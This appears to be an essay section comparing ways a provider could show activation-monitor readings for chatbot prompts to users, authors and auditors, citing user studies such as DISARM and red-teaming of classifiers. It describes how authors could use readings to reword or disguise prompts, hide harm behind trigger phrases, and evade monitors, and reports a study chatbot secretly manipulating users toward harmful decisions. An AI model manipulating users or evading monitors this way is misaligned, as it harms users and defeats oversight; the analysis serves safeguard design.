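Users have an interest in knowing how a chatbot is behaving, and they can't edit instructions that someone else wrote. The 2026 MIT study by Karny and colleagues is the only test of a display that shows them this. People with a chart gave ratings of the chatbot that were somewhat closer to its activation scores. People with a live chart said they checked it much more often than people with a static chart did, although the static chart got higher ratings for clarity. The researchers mainly have companion chatbots in mind, because these often play characters whose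 behaviour is harder to predict.

If the provider shows the chart to users instead of developers, a developer can still open the chatbot as a user, check the chart and edit the prompt. The provider can slow this by showing the chart only after the chatbot is published and limiting how often a developer can republish. Users who want harmful output can also test their own messages against the chart, so it is better suited to traits like flattery than to weapons or hacking.

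Auditors, by contrast, need the readings to find the monitor's weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave government red-teamers direct access to its classifier scores, and that this helped them refine their attacks. The post doesn't compare them with testers who lacked the scores, so it doesn't show how much the scores helped. Still, it is a good reason to give the scores to trusted testers and to be wary of giving them to everyone.

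The UK AI Security Institute confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Companies can also withhold access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Honest prompt writers get no reading when only outside auditors have access, but they benefit if the auditors find that a monitor raises too many false alarms.

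### Pointing to the passage

A provider could also highlight the part of a prompt that causes concern, without giving a score. Underlining "always take my side" shows the author what to change, which a long flattery wedge doesn't. Highlighting at most one of five sentences reveals at most 2.6 bits of information, compared with about 133 bits for showing a percentage for every word of a 20-word prompt.

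The best evidence for this form comes from a study of chatbot replies. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that puts a small tag under a manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlights the phrase, names the tactic and explains how it may influence the reader. An early version also had a permanent side panel that counted and listed every tactic. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel and preferred to see the problem marked in the message. This gives us reason to doubt that a chart beside the text is the best way to reach prompt writers.

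In the main study, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half of them had DISARM. On a scale from 0 to 100, the beliefs of people with DISARM moved 3.30 points towards the chatbot's goal, 78 percent less than the 15.30 points for those without it.

The groups differed by about half a standard deviation, but the interface had an advantage that a real product would lack. Smith and colleagues took its labels from the plan in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. They had also tried a text classifier, but it barely agreed with two human annotators (0.010 to 0.106, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.352 to 0.486). An activation probe might do better, but nobody has tested one in this interface.

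People who had DISARM also saw a compulsory notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Smith and colleagues did not test the notice separately, so it alone may have caused much of the effect.

Highlighting is riskier in a prompt than in a reply, because the author can rewrite the highlighted words. In the RECAST experiment, people who saw highlighted words and a live toxicity score wrote comments that scored lower but that human raters found more toxic. A provider could reduce the temptation to reword a prompt just to lower its score by highlighting whole sentences, explaining the likely effect on users and leaving out the score. Nobody has tested whether this is enough.

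### How the designs compare

Karny and colleagues tested a full chart with prompt authors and two versions of a chart with users. Neither study included bands, delays or a held-back monitor.

| Design | Honest author | Author who only wants to pass | Author who wants harmful output | Tested on live activation readings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout with a held-back monitor | Keeps the chart, but may get an unexplained refusal | Can't see whether a trick fools the monitor | Has to learn from refusals | No |
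| Bands | Loses sight of small improvements | Can't rank similar drafts | Probably needs more tries | No |
| Delays and limits | Drafts more slowly, especially with delays | Gets fewer tries before launch | Needs more time or more accounts | No |
| Ladder display | Sees large improvements, but not setbacks | Gets few updates, but can use a blind spot | Gets few updates, but can use a blind spot | No |
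| Undisclosed test conversations | Waits longer for a more meaningful result | Usually has to improve the chatbot | Can hide harm behind a trigger phrase | No, because it grades replies |
| Chart for users | Can view it as a user | Can view it as a user and edit the prompt | Can test messages against it | Yes, for accuracy but not gaming |
| Scores for auditors | Gets no reading, but may get fewer false alarms | Gets no reading | Gets no reading and may face a stronger monitor | No controlled test |
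| Highlighted passage | Learns what to change | Learns what to reword | Learns what to disguise | No, DISARM used the chatbot's own plan |
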